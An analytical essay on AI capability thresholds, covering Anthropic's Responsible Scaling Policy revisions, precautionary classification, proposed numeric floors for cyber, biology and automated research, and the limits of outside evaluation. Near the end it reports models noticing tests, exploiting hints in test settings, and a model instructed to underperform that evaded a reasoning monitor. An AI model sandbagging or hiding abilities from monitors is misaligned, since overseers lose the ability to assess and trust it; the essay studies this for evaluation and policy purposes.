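Like the version before it, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, doesn't commit the company to particular tests. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company replaced prespecified tests in October 2024 with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer it had used in testing because it didn't think the science could support such a precise figure.

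Anthropic assessed Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 under a policy that already left the choice of tests open. It still set levels for individual trials in advance, as it had with the level of 2, but the policy didn't make those levels binding.

That policy required Anthropic to show that its model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 after a rule-out that it considered less clear than it would like. A critic could argue that an unclear rule-out isn't an affirmative case. Anthropic could answer that the trials, the expert interviews and the model's remaining errors made the case together, and that some doubt is unavoidable. The policy gave no measure of "sufficiently", so neither side could prove its point.

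Version 3.0 mainly changed what happens after a verdict. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. For novel weapons, it recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. When a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic is therefore committed to less than it recommends for the industry.

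Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes less emphasis on yes-or-no verdicts and more on the overall level of risk. This shift may produce better decisions, because the danger also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. But it gives outsiders less to test, because a company can defend an overall estimate of risk without stating whether any one ability is above or below a threshold.

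Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports, but it has to only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and contains significant redactions. For now, it defines "highly capable" in terms of the speed of AI research. A model could therefore cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without Anthropic having to get an outside review.

Anthropic's May 2026 revision, version 3.3, replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" in the threshold for novel weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification and not a substantive revision. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later company assessment found that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers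 but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that the models "may provide significant uplift" would have nearly amounted to admitting that one might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could reply that it had always meant the replacement of experts, and that helping with part of the work is not helping to produce a weapon. Either way, the verdict probably depended as much on the threshold's wording as on any test.

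Anthropic could make all these changes freely because the policy is voluntary. But it says its risk testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 also follows the compliance framework, so the same tests now serve a legal purpose as well.

### Treating a model as past the threshold

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. This is *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is below. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had "not determined" whether the model needed the stricter safeguards. The company was still investigating and might return to the weaker ones if they were enough.

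OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, the level in its voluntary policy for models that can meaningfully help novices, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. OpenAI has since described this practice in its compliance framework as an example of leaving a safety margin, saying that it has treated models as crossing a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence" when it could not rule out a crossing.

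The main argument for adding safeguards before a model is proven dangerous is that releasing a dangerous model without them may cause enormous and irreversible damage, while adding them to a harmless model costs money and annoys some users. Trials take weeks and are often inconclusive, so a company that waited for proof might release several models before it had any. Anthropic also wanted to find and fix problems with its stronger safeguards before they became essential, so it had decided to apply them to its next top model before knowing whether they were necessary.

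Precautionary classification also removes a company's incentive to run weak tests. If a company must add safeguards only after tests show that its model is dangerous, weak tests can spare it the expense. Precautionary classification requires safeguards until the company shows that the model is safe, which is harder to do with weak tests.

Anthropic expected its safeguard filters to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs. It created exemptions for organisations it had vetted, but a student or an independent biologist may not qualify. If a company keeps strict safeguards on a model that never needed them, people without an exemption have legitimate requests blocked and no finding to appeal against.

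A more serious objection is that no one may ever find out whether the model crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has little reason to pay for another trial. It gets credit for caution without conceding that its product is dangerous, and nobody can say it misclassified the model, because it made no claim about what the model could do. A regulator who wanted to know which model first gave beginners meaningful help with a weapon would find only that OpenAI and Anthropic had been unable to rule out that their models did.

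The practice also depends on the developer's willingness to apply it. When Anthropic had doubts about whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, it acted as if the model had. When it had doubts about Opus 4.5 and later Fable 5 at the higher threshold, it treated both models as below it. The doubts may not have been equally strong. Opus 4 had exceeded a rule-in level on one test, while the experts who used Opus 4.5 still made errors that would have ruined their work. But precaution was also easier at the lower threshold, because Anthropic had those safeguards ready when it needed them, and the safeguards for the higher threshold would have been much harder to build. Neither company has published a rule for how much doubt is enough to trigger precaution.

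In the AI research domain, Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6. The report at least gave outsiders arguments to dispute, which a classification alone does not.

Anthropic kept the cautious wording for more than a year. It "treated" Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and used the same verb for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In September, it made a finding about Mythos 5.1, writing that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". That finding came sixteen months after the release of Opus 4 and doesn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

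## Proposals to convert verbal thresholds into numbers

If every developer had to act at the same measured level, nobody would have to guess what Anthropic meant by "significantly help". In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues, a team coordinated by a researcher at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tried to derive such levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Companies would have to act once a model reached one of these levels, but could act earlier. The team proposed numbers for cyberattacks and automated research, but could not find a defensible number for biological weapons.

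### From acceptable harm to dangerous capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

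Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle because they limit the harm itself, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, then set its capability thresholds at the model abilities that would push risk above that level. They also found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was.

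Anterola and colleagues express risk as expected harm:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals try to extort 1,000 dental clinics a year. One attempt in ten succeeds and costs the clinic $500,000, so the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $50 million. A new model then attracts beginners, who make another 300 attempts and succeed in one out of five. The additional harm is 300 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $30 million. If the developer sells the model only to vetted customers, and this keeps out nine in ten beginners, the additional harm falls to $3 million. A developer with a limit of $10 million in additional harm could release the model to vetted customers but not to everyone.

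But nobody has these figures for a model that hasn't been released. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for estimating them. Researchers define the scenarios, model the path from attack to harm, estimate the harm without AI, choose indicators, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results.

The fifth step connects test scores to harm. Experts estimate how an attacker's chances would change with a model that could solve a given benchmark task. They first answer alone, then discuss and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second-round estimates. This takes a lot of work because a risk model often has dozens of such quantities, and the experts estimate each one at five levels of capability. With 30 quantities, each expert would make 150 estimates per round.

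The results can also go out of date quickly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop that did this for the hacking challenges in Cybench, and suggests using the results to convert future models' Cybench scores into probabilities of harm. Sixteen months later, Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it.

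### A trigger for cyberattacks

They chose a harder test, The Last Ones, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model tries to attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

Under the proposed floor, a model would need stronger safeguards if it completes all 32 steps at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Testers would set the number of attempts and the software around the model beforehand.

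| Model | Full completions | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

The interval covers the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result.

Anterola and colleagues give good reasons for drawing the line between zero and one completion. No model released before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completion marks a real change. This threshold is also harder to dispute than a 5% success rate, because nobody has to defend the choice of 5%. A public body runs the test, so the result doesn't depend on a developer's private questions.

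The rule has to include the token budget because models get further when they can use more tokens. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A model that fails at that budget might therefore succeed for a criminal who uses more tokens.

The range is also easier than most real targets. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, used no defenders, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's verbal threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so completing the range doesn't by itself show that a model can automate the attacks OpenAI describes. The model might still meet the threshold by finding and exploiting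 software flaws.

Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, for discovering flaws without human help and for complete attacks on hardened targets. Their candidate test for discovering flaws is the full version of CyberGym. They describe it as far from saturated, citing a top success rate of about 20% from a 2025 paper, but Anthropic's models have already saturated it. The team names no fixed test for attacks on hardened targets.

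### What ten attempts can show

To avoid basing a verdict on luck, Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. Any single success meets this condition, so it adds nothing to the requirement of at least one completion. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives 0.0025%.

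This barely weakens the trigger, since a model is very unlikely to complete 32 connected steps by accident, and one success is enough to show that it can. But if regulators wanted evidence that a model succeeds regularly, they would have to require the lower end of the interval to be above some positive figure. If that figure were 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would have missed this requirement with the 2 of 10 in the table, but met it with the 3 of 10 that AISI later reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

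Failures are harder to interpret. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as "< 0.05", but ten failures in ten attempts don't support this. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for 0 of 10 extends to 31%. Testers would need 59 failures without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The paper counts 15 failures for Claude Opus 4.5, but AISI's April chart included only five attempts by that model at the full budget, and five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%.

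Ten attempts are also too few to rank models reliably. Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeds" GPT-5.5 on this measure, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 6 to 2 would appear about 17% of the time.

More attempts would be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at the full budget at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 59 attempts would cost about $5,000. Newer models may cost more, but the amount would still be trivial for a company that can afford to train one. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance but sets no minimum, so a developer hoping to stay below the floor would have an incentive to choose a small number.

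### Where the dollar figures come from

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the yearly harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add, depending on how its developer releases it.

| Who can use the model | Additional expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
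| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with SB 53's $1 billion threshold but acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the statute counts property damage from a single incident and they count a year's worth of mostly small crimes. In their central estimate, the harm would fall below $1 billion only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of what full public access allows.

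They acknowledge that these totals have little support. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divide this sum among ten types of attack, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and damage so that the parts add up to $500 billion. They also assume how much each type would grow with AI and how much each form of release would reduce the harm. They call all these values "author-calibrated priors", meaning starting assumptions they chose themselves.

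Small changes in these assumptions can reverse a verdict. The figure for vetted customers depends on the assumption that vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers and somewhat less for others. If vetting let through a little over three times the assumed exposure, the harm would pass $1 billion.

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues count only extra attempts, which adds $12 billion. If existing criminals also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to the 60% assumed for the extra attempts, the figure would be $32 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 completions out of 10. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases of an attack, which the team took from a ransomware study, gives a success rate of 8.4%. The team notes this sevenfold difference but does not resolve it.

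The totals also depend little on the trigger. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and commodity malware, which the range doesn't test. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to a model that failed every attempt, although the proposed floor would not restrict it.

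Anterola and colleagues avoid this conflict by justifying the trigger by the change from no completions to some, rather than by the dollar figures. They use the dollar estimates to show which forms of release deserve scrutiny. This makes the trigger more robust, but it also means the cyber floor is a capability threshold chosen by judgment, much like OpenAI's, rather than calculated from an acceptable level of harm.

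They also leave out the benefits of AI for defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Even if better defence cancelled all the additional high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain in their model. But that remainder depends almost entirely on the disputed 60%, and would be less than $3 billion if the figure were 8.4%.

### Two releases in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the need for a common floor with two models from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, added safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published the model's results on the range. Anterola and colleagues call this "a functioning threshold commitment". Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so none of its protocols applied. They argue that both models would have triggered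 stronger safeguards under a common floor.

Both would have passed it. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 when AISI tested it later. Either result is enough to pass, but a floor would need a rule about retesting, because the company can keep improving a model without renaming it.

Besides overlooking the cyber tiers in the compliance framework, the comparison is unfair to Anthropic because it omits how the company released the model. Willison (2026) noted at the time that GPT-5.5 was generally available and Mythos Preview was not. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes Project Glasswing, the security-testing alliance with other companies that Anthropic announced alongside the model, and The Decoder reported that the newer version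 also went to partners. In Anterola and colleagues' harm model, limiting access to vetted customers removes more than 99% of the additional harm, while adding safety filters to public access removes about 42%. By that measure, Anthropic probably chose the safer release, even though its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

OpenAI's response was also less mechanical than the comparison implies, because the definition of High doesn't mention the range or a number of completions. OpenAI still had to judge that its results were enough. A common floor would have added an obligation in April. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a promise about cyber capability.

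### Why biology has no number yet

For biology, Anterola and colleagues looked for an indicator that could serve the same purpose as the cyber range. It had to be hard enough that models don't already get nearly everything right, be validated by experts beyond a single company, and cover the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. They found none that met all three conditions.

The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two criteria, but it covers only part of the path. The best models score about 52% on it, which is well above the experts' 22% but still leaves room for improvement. Scores on another set of long questions about biological threats have reached their ceiling. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering the whole path, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

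The second obstacle is the lack of a historical record. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against breach reports, victim surveys and insurance claims, and a wrong estimate will eventually conflict with some of them. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the base rate is effectively zero. Experts can estimate a beginner's chance of success at a particular stage and explain their disagreements, but no data exist that could show which of them is right, or whether two panels that agree are both wrong.

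Anterola and colleagues describe how they would set the floor if the missing estimates existed, but they do not give a number. They divide an attack into six stages, and experts would estimate how much a model helps at each. A computer would then run many simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the overall chance of success. At that level, a 10% probability that the model had at least doubled an attacker's chances would be enough. Uncertainty would therefore be a reason to act, which makes the rule cautious.

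They add that the help must come mainly at the hardest stages, which depend on physical access or hands-on skill, because gains at the easier, informational stages supposedly leave the overall chance unchanged. This doesn't follow from their formula. Suppose an attack has three stages, with chances of 50%, 2% and 10%. The overall chance is 0.1% (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1). A model that raises the first stage from 50% to 100% doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, and so does one that raises the second from 2% to 4%. Gains at an easier stage make almost no difference only if people almost always get through it already.

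A better argument for the condition is that when a model begins to help with the hardest stage, it is a warning sign of much larger increases in the overall chance. In this example, help at the first stage can at most double that chance, while help at the second, harder stage could multiply it by 50. Anterola and colleagues also caution that these barriers may not last, as automated laboratories and specialised design tools begin to replace human skill.

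Even a completed floor might be too high for California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people. The scenarios behind the biological floor involve mass casualties, so a model could make smaller attacks much more likely and remain below that floor.

### Five times faster for three months

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a condition that all three leading companies have already implicitly accepted, rather than estimate harm. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speedup sustained for "several months", Anthropic's is double the normal rate, and Google DeepMind refers only to substantial acceleration. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

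The first two thresholds, doubling a company's normal rate of progress and reaching five times that rate for "several" months, represent the same amount of extra progress if the doubling lasts a year and "several" means three. At double speed, a company makes two years of normal progress in one year, a gain of one year. At five times normal speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, which is also a gain of one year.

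The proposal uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure progress. A tester divides the difference in score between a company's new leading model and one released at least three months earlier by the time between them. The tester then compares this rate with the company's trend over an earlier, fixed period, so that the acceleration being measured doesn't raise the baseline.

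They tried this on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 points on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate of progress was about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, which they calculated from just two Claude models, was about 16 points a year. The new rate was therefore about 2.7 times the earlier one, well below five.

The same calculation shows the drawback of setting the floor to accommodate the most permissive company. The result, 2.7, exceeds Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling. Anthropic could reply that its threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause, and that it didn't intend progress to be measured by an index of benchmarks. But under a common floor, it could truthfully say that it was far below the industry standard. Even a company that made four years of normal progress every year would never reach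 the floor.

Probably no one could detect a crossing in time. The floor has the same delay as OpenAI's threshold, and a company will have gained at least 15 months' worth of progress before the test can detect it. Anterola and colleagues accept that their measure is retrospective. The new model's score reflects research done with earlier models, and by the time outsiders see the score, the company can already use the new model for the next round of research.

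A company can also stay below the floor by delaying a model's release. If Mythos Preview had scored 176, the rate would have been 5.2 times the trend and the model would have crossed the floor. Releasing it 60 days later with the same score would have lowered the rate to 3.6 times the trend, even though Anthropic's staff could have used the model throughout the delay. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but that date isn't always public, and they suggest that outside audits may be necessary.

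The index also can't show why progress accelerated. A company might have bought more computing power, for example. Anterola and colleagues respond that unusually fast progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever the cause, because it also brings dangerous abilities in other areas sooner. This is reasonable, but it turns a threshold for automated research into one for rapid progress from any cause.

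### Are common numbers worth having?

Anterola and colleagues want common numeric thresholds mainly because they fear a race to the bottom. When outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one and claim to have made the same commitment as its rivals, who then come under pressure to relax theirs. A shared numeric minimum would at least let outsiders see which thresholds are weaker.

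Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance restrains motivated reasoning. A company that has just spent heavily on a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. Anthropic was free to revise the warning level in its virology trial, but it couldn't have changed a level it shared with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Koessler and colleagues also value consistency. If a company measures different risks in the same units, it can notice when it spends far more to prevent one than another of equal size.

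But Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company that can't move the limit still has a reason to lower its risk estimate. In the dental clinic example, an analyst who expects 100 new attempts instead of 300 lowers the estimated additional harm from $30 million to $10 million. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because setting it means weighing possible deaths and damage against the technology's benefits.

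A test result such as the first completion of a range is less open to this kind of adjustment, but it may measure the wrong thing. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission on how to classify models, Vanschoren (2025) warns that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk and that a less capable model can still be dangerous. Fixed benchmarks may also miss harms that nobody foresaw. Vanschoren recommends more standardised tests that measure harmful behaviour as well as capability, and human experts to look for problems the tests miss.

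Microsoft and Anthropic object that fixed criteria become outdated too quickly, and events since July support them. AISI has built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. A floor based on the easier range was proposed less than five months earlier, but developers can no longer use it to tell which of the strongest models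 need the most protection.

A low floor could still be useful for weaker models. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weights model in cyber tasks when AISI tested it in July, and it stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. The first completion by a model that anyone can download would be important, because the developer could not withdraw the model or reliably restrict its use. A low floor would clearly mark that point, even if every leading closed model had passed it long before.

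Whether GPT-6 Astra met a threshold for attacking "hardened" networks would depend on which networks counted as hardened. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI security company Irregular found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI found that the same model could compromise a network with stronger controls. Both findings can be true because the targets were different.

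Companies would therefore have to agree on a specific test and on who may replace it. One solution would be a rule that a model crosses the floor if it completes whichever range AISI or a similar body currently designates. That body could then designate harder ranges as models improve, and developers would find it more difficult to train for the test. But each harder range would raise the level of ability at which safeguards become mandatory, unless models that had passed an earlier range remained subject to them.

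## What an outsider would need to show that a threshold was crossed

Companies have not agreed on a common test, so an outsider who suspects that a model has crossed a threshold must start from the threshold its developer wrote. To show a crossing, the outsider needs evidence so strong that the developer could not reasonably go on placing the model below the threshold. That requires:

- a threshold with a settled meaning;
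- a test that bears on it;
- access to the right version of the model;
- enough elicitation to bring out the ability;
- a baseline, if the threshold concerns uplift;
- a rule for turning results into a verdict.

### How each of these can be missing

Words such as "many" have no settled meaning until a developer applies them to a model. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest cyber level in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Like Tier 3 in the compliance framework, that level covers a model that develops exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" by itself. It also covers one that devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes successful attacks on a browser and an operating-system kernel, along with strong benchmark results. An outsider who uses another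 model to produce two comparable exploits can now cite OpenAI's classification as a precedent. But OpenAI withheld the products' names and configurations because some systems may still lack a fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether their own targets are equally hardened. A developer can also change a threshold's wording while outsiders are still collecting evidence, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons.

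A test may measure something too far removed from the threshold. As one check on whether a model could help experts create novel biological threats, OpenAI asks it to predict which mutations will appear in viruses that infect bacteria. The company calls this task "not directly threat relevant". If a model scored high, an outsider would still have to argue that predicting these mutations well helps someone design a weapon.

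An outsider may need to test a version of the model that the developer never releases publicly or has since replaced. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) stress in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators need lasting access to the same version so that others can repeat their tests.

Outsiders also rarely know how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies underestimate their models and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Even when a developer publishes the limits it set on a test, outsiders may doubt the result. In an Anthropic test of Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours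 of tool use and a million tokens. MCNAIR estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources and suspects that the score understates the model's ability.

An outsider needs a baseline to test a threshold for how much a model helps people, but not a threshold for what the model does alone. Getting that baseline means paying for a second group of participants and knowing which tools that group may use. OpenAI's cyber tiers don't specify those tools.

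Developers most often leave out the rule for deciding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard and found that none stated concretely which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. OpenAI does publish "indicative" levels. On a test of how mutations change a human protein, its level is 0.60, a figure informed by internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. A score of 0.61 would give outsiders good reason to ask questions, but OpenAI calls the level preliminary and expects to revise its methods and thresholds.

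### Why one success outweighs many failures

When a threshold describes an ability, saying that a model is below it means claiming that no reasonable combination of prompts, tools and computing power would bring out that ability. One genuine success refutes this claim, but a failed attempt does not prove it, because a different combination might still work.

The tests of Astra before its release illustrate this. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts let the model work for many hours with source code and up to 64 subagents, and it broke through the protections of a browser and a kernel. The targets may have differed, but if OpenAI had placed Astra below Critical, Irregular's results would have seemed to support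 that rating.

AISI treats failures with similar caution. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. One version's failure therefore doesn't establish a limit for later versions with the same name, though the later success doesn't prove that the first version could have completed the attack.

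An outsider can therefore refute a "below threshold" verdict more easily than confirm it. Outsiders who agree with such verdicts usually call a crossing unlikely. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, partly because nobody had credibly reported it doing so after months of public use. This argument also infers a lack of capability from a lack of success, but it draws on far more attempts than any evaluator could make. It is weaker for hacking or weapons, where safeguards stop ordinary users from seeing what the model can do.

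An outsider would also need to show that a success was genuine. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's code into attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled, so its score partly reflected memory. On a biology test, some early versions worked out from the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings that only one of five candidates was correct. In the browser attack, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

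This asymmetry helps outsiders only when the threshold is defined by something they can observe, such as whether a model produces a working exploit for a hardened browser. If a novice completes a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, that one success doesn't show "meaningful" uplift, because the novice might have managed with a search engine. A single spectacular attack in a test also wouldn't show that a model had crossed a harm-based threshold such as Google DeepMind's.

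### What stands in an outsider's way

The most common obstacle is that safeguards on a public model hide what it can do. OpenAI asked Astra 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The model scored 63%, well below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning mark. But about 16 of the answers counted as wrong were refusals or deliberately incomplete replies. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts these as correct. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, gives 38 correct out of 44, or 86%. A researcher who relied on the 63% score would wrongly conclude that the model was below the warning mark.

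Researchers can partly work around this. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, used chemistry questions that were harmless enough to pass the safety filters but related to dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of them correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, and GPT-4o complied with half. The method measures a model's knowledge separately from its compliance with dangerous requests, but having that knowledge is several steps away from helping someone build a weapon.

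Safeguards can hide an ability but not create one, so a researcher who gets a working exploit out of the public product has shown at least as much as one who gets it from an unrestricted version.

Outsiders can't examine a model that a company uses only internally unless the company invites them to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this kind of access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Without an invitation, outsiders may not know that a stronger model exists. Even a clear numeric threshold is of little use to them if only the company can see the figure to compare with it, as with the computing power used to develop the Claude models.

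Developers keep many of their most relevant tests private, often for good reason. Once a test is public, its answers may end up in training data, and a model can then answer from memory. OpenAI's newest biology tests use unpublished laboratory results partly for this reason. But a critic can't repeat a private test. One solution is for an independent body to hold the questions and run the test on request, as SecureBio does with its virology test.

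Uplift trials need many participants. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the baseline tools and 25% complete it with the model. A researcher needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone works for two eight-hour days, the trial takes 3,200 hours of participants' time, and the researcher may also have to pay for laboratories and graders. A researcher with ordinary access could give participants only the public model, so a finding of little uplift might reflect the model's safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

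Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples from alignment tests, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop may not mean that the newer model recognises tests less often, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test matters most if a model then hides its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides abilities on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that if it tried to, "we would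 likely be unable to catch it reliably". Outsiders would be even less likely to catch it, because they often see only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Outsiders' own tests can become too easy as well. METR measures the longest task a model can complete by itself, based on how long the task takes a human. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that these measurements become unstable above 16 hours and that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. METR could still recognise a much stronger model but could not make precise comparisons.

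### The UK AI Security Institute as an outside measurer

AISI overcomes more of these obstacles than almost any other outsider. The British government set it up in 2023, and in about two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It builds its own tests and often examines models before public release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet, meant to show what a model can do for someone who misuses it.

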